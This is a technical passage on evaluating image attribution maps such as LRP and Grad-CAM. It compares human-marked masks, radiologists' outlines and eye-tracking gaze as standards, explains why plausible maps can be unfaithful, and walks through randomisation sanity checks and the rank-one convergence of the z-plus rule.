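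Even a perfect outline shows only where the object is, so a map of an animal's head and a map of its tail get the same score against a mask of the whole animal. A classifier may not treat the parts alike. When Gibaru and Nyiri divided the relevance by body part, the head received about 2.5 times as much per pixel as the body.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021), Saporta, Gui and colleagues had two radiologists outline every finding in a set of chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists outlined the findings again and marked the most representative point of each. Both groups had an easier task than the network because they were told which findings to look for, while the network had to determine which findings were present.

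Chapagai and colleagues used these marks on 520 of the findings to measure agreement directly. They report that the second group's point fell inside the first group's outline 88.8% of the time. Radiologists agreed less about the full extent of some findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps of one attribution method had an IoU 56% higher than the second group's. An IoU cannot exceed 1, so the second group's average was at most 0.64.

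Eye tracking records where people look without requiring them to mark anything, but where they look depends on their task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, used eye movements from two tasks with the same photographs. In one, participants named the object aloud as quickly as possible, and the image vanished when they answered. In the other, they saw the label and typed an explanation of why it fitted, as if for a young child. Grad-CAM maps resembled gaze from the explanation task more closely than gaze from the naming task. Liu and colleagues suggest that people naming an object stop looking once they have seen enough, whereas people explaining a label look for everything relevant. Studies that report agreement with "human attention" therefore also need to report the viewers' task.

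### Comparing maps with gaze

A gaze map has no sharp boundary. Researchers usually blur the recorded fixations into a smooth map, and then compare this with the attribution map pixel by pixel. One common measure is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σₚ (Rₚ − R̄)(Hₚ − H̄) / √( Σₚ (Rₚ − R̄)² · Σₚ (Hₚ − H̄)² )

Here Hₚ is the value of the human map at pixel p, and the bars denote averages over the image. Doubling every score in the attribution map does not change r. Liu and colleagues also used the root mean square error, which measures the size of the differences between the maps and so depends on their scale.

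Correlation penalises fine detail in an attribution map. Suppose the human map is 1 on 20 of 100 pixels and zero elsewhere, and the attribution map is 2 on alternate pixels of that region and zero elsewhere. All the relevance lies within the region that humans marked, but r is only 0.67. Spreading the same relevance evenly over the region would raise r to 1. Relevance maps are often speckled in this way, so smoothing them may raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

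The sign of the relevance scores also complicates the comparison, because people can look at evidence against a label as well as for it. In the digit example, a viewer deciding between "4" and "9" would probably look at the gap at the top. A map for "9" that correctly gave this gap negative relevance would then correlate less with the gaze map.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond saliency*, compared relevance maps with a substitute for human gaze. They ran LRP maps through a saliency algorithm, which predicts what will catch a viewer's eye by finding patches that stand out from the rest of the image, and called the result a Salient Relevance map. They then compared this map with the same algorithm's output on the original photographs, which they used as their "gold standard" for human perception.

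They measured agreement by structural similarity, which compares two maps in small windows and averages the results. If a and b are the two maps' means in a window, s² and t² their variances, and c their covariance, the similarity is

(2ab + k₁)(2c + k₂) / ((a² + b² + k₁)(s² + t² + k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. On 500 random ImageNet photographs, using a network called AlexNet, the Salient Relevance maps were on average 1.70 times as similar to the standard as the plain relevance maps were.

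This result is weak evidence of agreement with people, since no viewers took part. The Salient Relevance maps and the standard had also both gone through the same algorithm, which could account for much of the improvement. A ratio can also be high when agreement is low. For a photograph of a rabbit in bushes, the similarity rose from 0.049 to 0.083, a ratio of 1.69. Li and colleagues averaged the ratios because the similarities varied so much between images.

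The scoring can also penalise a map that fits the network's answer. In one of their examples, a photograph of a grey wolf running from an ox, the saliency algorithm marked the wolf, but the network (VGG-16) labelled the image "ox" and the Salient Relevance map marked the ox. The map would therefore lose points for differing from the standard.

Liu and colleagues recorded eye movements for 144 ImageNet photographs in 18 classes. They compared the resulting gaze maps with maps from Grad-CAM and a variant of it, but did not test LRP. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test and an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The human gaze maps did worse than the Grad-CAM maps on both, which suggests that people relied on partly different features from the two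 classifiers tested, ResNet-50 and Xception.

They then built a method with eight adjustable parameters and fitted it to make its maps resemble gaze. On images not used for fitting, the maps' correlation with gaze from the explanation task rose above 0.7. In most cases, however, the maps became slightly less faithful to the model.

The result was different for object detection, where a network must locate every vehicle in a driving scene. Groups of 49 and 27 people searched two sets of 160 scenes for vehicles. Their gaze maps usually scored better on the insertion test than the existing attribution maps, even though the participants knew nothing about the networks. Fitting the new method to gaze improved plausibility and, on most measures, faithfulness.

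Across individual images, though, the link was weak. A map's similarity to gaze correlated with its insertion score at 0.18 for one detector and 0.09 for the other. The correlations with the deletion score were −0.03 and −0.04, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Similarity to gaze would therefore be a poor way to tell which individual maps to trust, even in the task where gaze was a good guide overall.

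Whether a model's maps match human gaze as well as people match one another can depend on the score. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021), one model's maps matched radiologists' gaze almost as well as the radiologists matched one another when measured by a shuffled correlation. Shuffled scores are meant to discount places where people look in every image, such as the centre. But on scores based on the area under a curve, the radiologists matched one another clearly better than the maps matched them.

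The best maps in that comparison gave every abnormality equal weight, possibly because radiologists have to check for all abnormalities, including those that turn out to be absent. Their gaze would then reflect the whole search, whereas a relevance map normally explains the score for one diagnosis.

### Radiologists and other experts

Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, including LRP, on ten findings in chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They averaged over 30 networks for each combination of method and architecture, and used only X-rays where the network had correctly detected the finding. They turned each map into an outline using Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. A second thresholding method gave similar results.

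All seven methods did worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but on average its IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The IoU gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. Grad-CAM generally did worse on findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred in several places.

The two scores sometimes conflicted for the same image. One map of fluid around the lung had an IoU of only 0.078 but still counted as a hit because its peak lay inside the outline. A low IoU may therefore mean that a map highlighted the right place but not its full extent.

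The most puzzling results are for support devices such as pacemakers, which the networks detected almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark cannot show whether the map or the network is responsible for the mismatch, the same difficulty as with the cat on the road. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* concludes that such maps may not be ready for wide use.

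LRP did better in another chest X-ray comparison, *SHAMSUL* (2023), where it had clearly the highest hit rate of four methods. Grad-CAM had the most balanced IoU across the findings. The two benchmarks used different networks and procedures, and possibly different propagation rules, so their results don't necessarily conflict, and neither ranking applies to LRP in general.

Chapagai and colleagues examined whether a hospital could use a localisation score to detect that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They did not test LRP. On the 520 findings that radiologists had marked with points, the Grad-CAM peak was inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer.

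The hit rate varied widely by finding. The convolutional network scored 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. The heart is large and sits in much the same place on every X-ray, so a map that marked the same region every time might also score well on it.

To look for errors, they measured each map's enrichment in the chest region and checked whether it was higher for correct positive findings than for false alarms. They compared this with the network's own confidence, measured as the distance of its score from the decision threshold. For the convolutional network, the areas under the curve were:

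| Signal | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment in the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was no better than chance at the first two sites. It was informative in Hanoi, but much of that difference seems to come from which findings the network reported there. Adding enrichment to an error detector that already used confidence improved the detector by at most 0.011, and made it worse in Hanoi.

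Scoring a map against the whole chest is a loose test, which may explain part of the failure. A false positive for pneumonia is presumably also based on something in the chest, so its map will look anatomically sensible. Scoring against the exact outline of the disease would be stricter, but nobody has such an outline for a new patient.

Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, found a similar result for a network that estimates heart rate from face video. They measured how much of each map fell on skin, the only place where the pulse is visible. Among clips of the same person under the same conditions, this share was unrelated to the error in the estimated heart rate.

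In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 studies of microscope images of tissue. They advise checking maps against regions marked by experts and comparing maps across scanners and hospitals. They also call for shared test sets marked by several pathologists, so that disagreement between experts is visible. For LRP, they ask researchers to report the propagation rules and add deletion or insertion tests.

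Their terms "causability" and "causal validity" correspond roughly to plausibility and faithfulness, and they argue that clinical trust requires both.

### Evidence outside the mask

Bach and colleagues tested whether blank pixels that their digit maps marked as relevant, such as those in the gap at the top of a 4, mattered to the network. They chose not to score the maps against masks of the ink, which would have counted relevance on those pixels as an error.

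The experiment used 1,011 images of threes and 983 of fours, and flipped the blank pixels with the highest positive relevance from white to black. The network's score for the correct digit fell quickly, and the flips turned the threes into eights. The blank areas were therefore real evidence, because the shape of a digit depends on where there is no ink as well as where there is. Flipping a blank pixel also adds ink, so the test cannot separate the effect of losing a useful gap from that of adding a misleading stroke, though for digits these are the same change.

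Their other objection was that a classifier may also use the scene around the object. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by the sky, a map that highlights the sky scores lower against a mask of the aeroplane, even though it correctly shows what the network used.

A method can score well against a mask because it is unable to show evidence outside it. If white pixels are stored as zero, LRP-0 assigns all the relevance to the ink, so 100% of it falls inside the mask even for a network with random weights. Masks are a fairer standard for synthetic images, where researchers can control which region contains the evidence.

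## Why a map that looks right can still be wrong

People who accept a map because it marks the object are assuming that the model uses what a person would look at. Viewers easily make this assumption, since people tend to project their own beliefs onto a model, but what the model uses is what they need the map to find out. If they don't already know what the classifier relied on, they can't work it out from how the map looks.

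*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, requires a faithful map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. It adds that visual inspection is not enough to check this. A viewer compares the map with the photograph and with their own knowledge of cats, and neither contains any information about the network. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of how researchers judge explainable AI (XAI), describes this as conditional independence, meaning that once the map is known, its plausibility gives no further information about how the model reached its decision. If two networks relied on different evidence but had the same map, a viewer would have to judge it equally plausible for both.

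### Four cases

The four combinations for the cat and the road have a general form, in which a model relies either on the object or on the background and a map marks one or the other:

| Model used | Map marks | Viewer's impression | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | Looks right | Yes |
| Background | Object | Looks right | No |
| Background | Background | Looks wrong | Yes |
| Object | Background | Looks wrong | No |

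A viewer can't tell from a plausible map whether it correctly explains a sensible model or hides a shortcut the model uses. When a map looks wrong, the viewer also can't tell whether it exposes a shortcut or is itself mistaken. The first confusion is probably worse, because a map that looks right gives nobody a reason to investigate.

Wang and Wang point out that the problem is easy to miss while models behave sensibly, because faithful maps then look right too. To expose it, they used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, whose score is a sum of weights times pixel values, so each pixel's contribution is known exactly. The pixel with the largest contribution always lay inside the box around the digit, which gave a pointing-game score of 100%. They then changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it contributed most to every class. Since all the classes gained the same amount,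 the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pointing-game score fell to 0%, although the explanation was as exact as before.

The example is slightly artificial. The corner pixel did not affect which digit the model predicted, so a map of the difference between two logits would have left it out. But the explanation was correct as a map of a single logit, and it still counted as a complete failure under the localisation score.

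### A hundred photographs

Suppose a model relies on the object in 80 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 20. A method that always marks the object produces maps that look right in all 100 photographs, but 20 of them don't show what the model used. A perfectly faithful method marks whatever the model used, so 20 of its maps mark the background and look wrong. Ranking the two methods by how plausible their maps look would therefore favour the less faithful one.

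The method that always marks the object also gives the viewer no information about what the model relied on. The probability that the model relied on the object is 80% before the viewer sees the map and still 80% afterwards. All the method's errors are on the 20 photographs where the model used the background, which are the ones an inspector most needs to find. A method can come close to this behaviour unintentionally, for example by tracing the strongest edges in the photograph.

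Most methods lie somewhere between these two. Let a be the proportion of the 80 object photographs in which the map marks the object, and b the proportion of the 20 background photographs in which it does so. Then

plausibility = 0.8a + 0.2b

faithfulness = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − b)

| Method | a | b | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 60% | 40% | 56% | 60% |
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 74% | 90% |
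| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Always marks the object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Raising a increases both plausibility and faithfulness, so a researcher who turns the noisy method into the careful one will get maps that look better and are more faithful. Raising b increases plausibility but lowers faithfulness by the same amount. Plausibility can exceed 80% only if the method marks the object in some photographs where the model used the background. The researcher can't tell when the maps have passed this point, because nobody knows in advance that the model used the object in 80% of the photographs.

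### Choosing methods for their looks

Researchers who judge maps by eye while developing methods favour plausibility, just as an analyst does when picking a propagation rule that way. Variants with a high b therefore have an advantage even if everyone involved wants faithful maps. Publication can then favour plausibility again. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes a common strategy of presenting individual examples that look reasonable and may be cherry-picked. A method with faithful but odd-looking maps would do badly if presented this way.

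Numerical tests don't necessarily remove this bias, since localisation scores also reward a high b. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of papers that introduced new methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative test, 68 used plausibility, which made it the most common of the twelve criteria. In a separate study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% chose a method by its plausibility.

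Practice may have improved since then. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed new methods and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, because the model's classifications matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44.1% had compared explanations with expert knowledge and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

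A map can look right without being faithful to the model, as a sign-language study illustrates. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients separately at each position. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. The sharper maps might seem the better explanation because some of the signs differ only in the position of one finger.

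Ahmed and Syfullah tested both on 200 images. They ran deletion and insertion tests, with blurring as the way to remove pixels, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A good map has a low area for deletion and a high one for insertion. They also multiplied each image by its map, which dims everything the map leaves out, and recorded the average loss of confidence:

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Average loss of confidence |
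|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |

The sharper maps did worse on all three measures. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so a map restricted to the fingers leaves out much of that evidence. The loss of confidence is partly due to map size, since a compact map leaves less of the image visible, but the deletion and insertion tests depend only on how the pixels are ranked. The comparison involved a single network and no viewers rated the maps, so it is evidence about sharpness more than about plausibility in general, but it still gives a reason not to take a clean map as a sign of quality.

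Training a network to withstand noise also tends to make its maps more plausible. Nielsen and colleagues tested such networks on four datasets with six attribution methods and found that their maps were not consistently more faithful. They measured faithfulness by adding a faint copy of the map to the image and recording how far accuracy fell, a test that probably favours maps close to the gradient. They advise researchers to work on the robustness of models instead of new ways to make maps visually appealing.

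### Training a model to have plausible maps

The pressure towards plausible maps can also enter the training of the model itself. Explanation-guided learning adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · map loss

The map loss is large when the map differs from the region people have marked, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The hope is that a model whose maps fall on the object will also learn to rely on the object.

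In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner that matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the training images. After training, they assigned the shortcuts at random and measured accuracy again. They also showed the models the clothing alone and the shortcut alone, to see which the models could classify.

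Penalising the maps increased the share of relevance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. That figure is generous, because λ was chosen to maximise this accuracy. The maps improved most for explanation methods closely related to the gradient, the kind of map used in training, and less for methods that hide parts of the image and observe the output. The training seems to have changed how the maps look more than how the models behave.

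Dembinsky and colleagues got better results with a simpler use of the same masks. They trained the models on additional images that showed only the clothing, without penalising the maps. Average accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points, and the models relied more on the clothing, although the maps became only modestly more plausible. This worked best for the corner square and for strongly misleading backgrounds. It helped less when the shortcut was a colour cast over the whole image, because isolating the clothing doesn't remove the colour from it.

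In one experiment with the corner square, Dembinsky and colleagues combined several forms of guidance. The model became more accurate and relied less on the square, and its maps highlighted the clothing more. But the maps scored lower on a faithfulness test that alters pixels. The researchers suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the model had. Before the guidance, a map could score well on faithfulness because it marked the square. They relate the results to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

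None of the maps in these experiments came from LRP, and the images were synthetic. But Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that attribution maps in general can change arbitrarily while a model's predictions barely change.

### When agreement is evidence

Plausibility still has some value as evidence, since it correctly ranks the noisy, careful and perfect methods in the table. It does so because the model relies on the object in most photographs and these three methods make errors equally often in both kinds of photograph. If the model relied on the object in only 20 of the 100, their plausibility scores would be 44%, 26% and 20%, reversing the ranking. If a method errs mostly by highlighting the object, as the always-object method does, the ranking can fail even when the model relies on the object in most photographs.

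High accuracy makes the first condition more likely, but only if the accuracy holds on images where the shortcuts don't work. The accuracy of the horse classifier that relied on the copyright tag did not hold on such images. In a more extreme case, Wang and Wang imperceptibly altered ImageNet photographs to raise the correct class's score in a VGG-16 network with random weights. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 99.96%, although the network had learned nothing about any object. Its Grad-CAM maps looked poor. There is no reason to expect even a faithful map of this network to mark the objects, so a viewer who blamed Grad-CAM could have been mistaken.

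A map's agreement with human judgement is much stronger evidence when researchers know what the model uses. They know this for the linear digit classifier, and they can know it for planted evidence if a separate test confirms that the model relies on it. Knowledge of the task can also help. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that penalising maps can work when the marked region reflects the real causes, and cite a study of cracks in materials that took its target maps from the stress field around the crack tip. A box around a cat isn't based on that kind of causal knowledge.

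Another defence of plausibility is that people have to understand an explanation before they can use it. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that a useful explanation must be intelligible, which requires plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility among its goals because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider explanations valuable only if people can understand and act on them, but add that faithfulness is necessary in most cases.

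This argument is sound for a map's form, because smoothing away speckle or choosing a colour scale with white at zero can help a viewer without moving the relevance to a different part of the picture. It is weaker for a map's content. The map that marked the copyright tag in the horse photograph was implausible, yet anyone could understand it at a glance. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* likewise describes plausibility as sufficient but not necessary for understanding.

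What an explanation needs to show also depends on its purpose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), a paper on language models, argues that someone who wants to learn how to solve a problem needs an explanation that matches human reasoning. For images, the equivalent might be a medical student who wants to see where a fracture is. A map that marks the fracture would serve the student well even if the classifier had used something else, as long as nobody presents the map as an explanation of the classifier's decision.

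A plausible map is also a reasonable sign of a correct prediction only where someone has measured the connection between the two, and in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues that connection was weak or absent. For five images that the sign-language network misclassified, Ahmed and Syfullah compared the map for the correct sign with the map for the predicted one, and both highlighted the same hand. Across 40 errors, the network's average confidence in the wrong sign was 81%. The maps may well have been faithful, since the network could have relied on the hand and still confused two similar signs. But a user who saw a confident answer and a map centred on the hand would have had little reason to doubt the answer.

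### Persuasion and the value of odd maps

The 2023 critique calls a plausible explanation of a wrong decision misleading, and argues that choosing methods for plausibility makes misleading explanations more common. It makes the same objection even to methods that are already reasonably faithful. Several explanations of the same decision can all be fairly accurate, and picking the most convincing one each time raises people's trust in individual decisions, including the wrong ones. It also cites an experiment in which misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

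Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call pursuing plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue. They argue that whoever gives an explanation aims to persuade, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. In one of their examples, a program classifies a film review as negative because it mentions Iran. The program highlights the word "disappointed" instead, because its training rewarded highlights that resemble human ones. A reader would see an innocent mistake about the review's tone and miss the prejudice.

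The example involves text, but a relevance map could mislead in the same way if it marked a patient's lung while the classifier relied on a hospital tag. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) raises the same concern, and Sun (2026) adds in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such explanations can hide a model's failures. The ethical objection is strongest when someone will act on the map believing it shows how the model reached its output. The objection is weak when an analyst smooths a map for readability and reports the smoothing.

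Contrary to the usual preference, Wang and Wang argue that implausible explanations are the "really useful" ones. In their view, an explanation should show where the model departs from what people know, so that people can correct the model. The map of the copyright tag showed such a departure, and a method that always marked the horse would have missed the tag.

An odd map is more useful when the method that produced it is more faithful. In the example of the hundred photographs, the careful method marks the background in 26, and the model did use the background in 18 of those, or 69%. The noisy method marks the background in 44 photographs but is right about only 12, or 27%, so most of its odd maps are false alarms. The method that always marks the object produces no odd maps, so an analyst relying on it would miss all 20 photographs in which the model used the background.

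## Testing whether a map depends on the model's weights and the class

Changing the network can test whether a map describes it, which the map's appearance cannot show. If someone replaces the learned weights with random numbers and the map stays the same, the map can't be showing anything the network learned. Similarly, a map that explains why a network chose "tabby cat" should change when the analyst explains "fox" instead.

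*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made replacing a model's weights a standard test. The paper did not apply the test to LRP, but later researchers did and found that several LRP variants fail.

### Randomising a network step by step

The randomisation test has three versions:

1. Top-down: compute the map for the trained network. Replace the weights of the final layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image and class. Then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
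2. One layer at a time: randomise a single layer, compute the map, restore the layer and move on to the next. This shows which layers the map depends on.
3. Shuffled labels: assign the training labels at random and train a second network of the same design until it has memorised them. Compare its maps with those of the network that had the correct labels.

In the third version, Adebayo and colleagues trained each network to more than 95% accuracy on shuffled labels, though it did no better than chance on new images. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

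After each step, the analyst measures how similar the new map is to the original. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps' edge directions and also used the structural similarity index and the Spearman correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels. They computed the Spearman correlation both with and without the signs of the scores, and the two results can differ greatly. Suppose the trained network's map of four pixels is (4, −3, 2, −1) and the randomised network's map is (4, 3, −2, −1). The correlation is 0.2 with the signs and 1 without them, because the maps differ only in their signs.

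They ran the top-down test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network that they randomised in 17 steps, and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. Maps from the gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the code that had kept these maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own experiments, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer.

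Gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird remained visible in the maps after several steps, and the correlation stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the image also dominates when multiplied by random numbers. LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient times input in a ReLU network, so this result applies to it too.

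### A convincing map without a network

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It is not trained on data and does not use a classifier. On three photographs, its output closely resembled the maps from some of the methods, especially guided backpropagation. A viewer who expects the object to be highlighted will see its outline in the edge detector's output and may mistake it for an explanation.

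Even an untrained network can produce such outlines. Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a network that slides one random 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine neighbouring neurons, and its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to the active ones. In a uniform area, these neurons are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradients differ and the outline appears in the map.

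### Why z-plus loses the upper layers

Sixt and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for the failure of z-plus, the rule that passes relevance only through positive contributions. One can write each layer's division of relevance as a matrix in which each column lists the shares that one upper neuron sends to the neurons below. With z-plus, no share is negative and each column adds up to one. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together and applying the product to the relevance at the output gives the map.

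In the lower layer of the small network from earlier, z-plus sends all of h₁'s relevance to x₁. It sends two thirds of h₂'s relevance to x₁ and one third to x₂. The matrix therefore has the columns (1, 0) and (2/3, 1/3). Suppose that a deeper network divides relevance in these proportions in several successive layers. The table shows where one unit of relevance ends up, depending on which of the two top neurons it starts from. The cosine measures how closely the two results point in the same direction, with 1 meaning that they differ only in scale:

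| Number of layers | Start at first neuron | Start at second neuron | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.667, 0.333) | 0.894 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.889, 0.111) | 0.992 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.963, 0.037) | 0.9993 |

After three layers, the starting point hardly matters. Each new column is a weighted average of the columns produced by the layers below, and averages lie closer together than the things averaged. In the limit, all the columns are multiples of a single pattern c, and the product C has rank one:

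C = cγᵀ,  Cv = (γᵀv) · c

Here v is the relevance that enters from above and γ is a fixed list of weights. For any v, the result is c times a number. The upper layers can change that number, which strengthens, weakens or flips the sign of the whole map, but they cannot move relevance from one pixel to another. Scaling the map for display removes even the change in strength.

Sixt and colleagues proved this for infinite sequences of non-negative matrices that converge to a limit, provided that the limit has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. The second condition excludes, for example, a layer in which every neuron passes all its relevance to a different neuron below, so that relevance from different neurons never mixes. Real networks have finitely many layers, so it matters how quickly the columns converge. In simulations with random non-negative matrices sized like VGG-16's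 layers, the columns were identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly than that simulation suggests. Relevance passes only between neurons within small patches, so the pattern becomes fixed at each location first, and differences between distant locations last longer. With negative shares, convergence is still possible but no longer guaranteed, because they can make the columns less alike.

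### The same map for a cat and a dog

Sixt and colleagues ran several tests on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one, they left the network intact and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a class chosen at random. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge, including z-plus, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

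For one photograph, z-plus produced almost identical maps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" logits. After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the difference between them, measured by the absolute differences between pixels, was 0.000371. A viewer who saw only the "Persian cat" map would probably think it showed what made the network recognise a cat.

In the top-down test, the same methods produced nearly unchanged maps even when some convolutional layers were random. Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence directly by passing two random sets of relevance scores from an upper layer down to the pixels and calculating the cosine between the results. Five random draws per image gave 1,000 paths. The cosine reached at least 0.99 for every modified backward rule they tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. The alpha-beta rule converged with its usual weights of 2 and −1,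 despite its negative shares. With weights of 5 and −4, it converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy.

LRP-0 does not have this problem because it is equivalent to gradient times input, and the gradient does not converge in this way. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference image, tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. They concluded that negative relevance is crucial for distinguishing between classes.

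LRP-0 passes this test, but z-plus did far better in Gibaru and Nyiri's deletion tests on VGG-16, so passing does not make LRP-0 the better rule overall.

Composites partly solve the problem. Sixt and colleagues tested a composite that uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, which has three dense layers, the maps changed when the weights were randomised, but the change mostly made broad regions stronger or weaker and left the fine detail within them unchanged. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the maps still converged across the whole image. Below that dense layer, an averaging layer treats all locations alike, and the few convolutions below that already cover most of the 7 by 7 grid.

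Another remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This can reveal a small difference between the two maps, but Sixt and colleagues point out that the underlying convergence remains.

They also suggest why more people had not noticed the problem. Most ImageNet photographs have a single labelled object, so a map for another class has no second object to mark. And when a map looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network.

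### How much should a map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a good map should not always change as much as possible. Several of them had helped to introduce LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but readers can check their arguments. They agree that a map should respond to the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

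Their first argument concerns noise. The structural similarity index depends on the covariance between two maps, and independent noise has a covariance of zero. The similarity is then at most

k₂ / (s² + t² + k₂)

where s² and t² are the variances of the two maps and k₂ is a small constant. If both variances are 0.05 and k₂ is 0.0009, this is 0.009, almost a perfect score. One could even generate random pixels from a code computed from the weights and the class. That map would change completely whenever either changed, but it would explain nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success in the test may have nothing to do with what the network learned.

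Binder and colleagues also argue that top-down randomisation leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the unrandomised lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot either, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank in both cases.

Features with large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues calculate the probability that a group of weakly active neurons outweighs a group of strongly active ones when a neuron above combines them with random weights. If the groups are the same size, the strong group's activations are at least ten times larger, and its total contribution is positive, this probability is at most about 3%.

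They illustrated this with LRP maps for VGG-16, using LRP-0 in the dense layers and a gamma rule that was stronger in layers closer to the input. When they randomised everything above layer 12, the outlines of a fish and the fingers holding it remained visible with five different sets of random weights. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections, they randomised a single convolutional layer near the top. The 1,000 logits before and after were still clearly correlated, and the map hardly changed. Most of the signal had bypassed the random layer through the skip connections, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

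Binder and colleagues then compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the network's output much more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank image and the actual one. This ranking of the methods was nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

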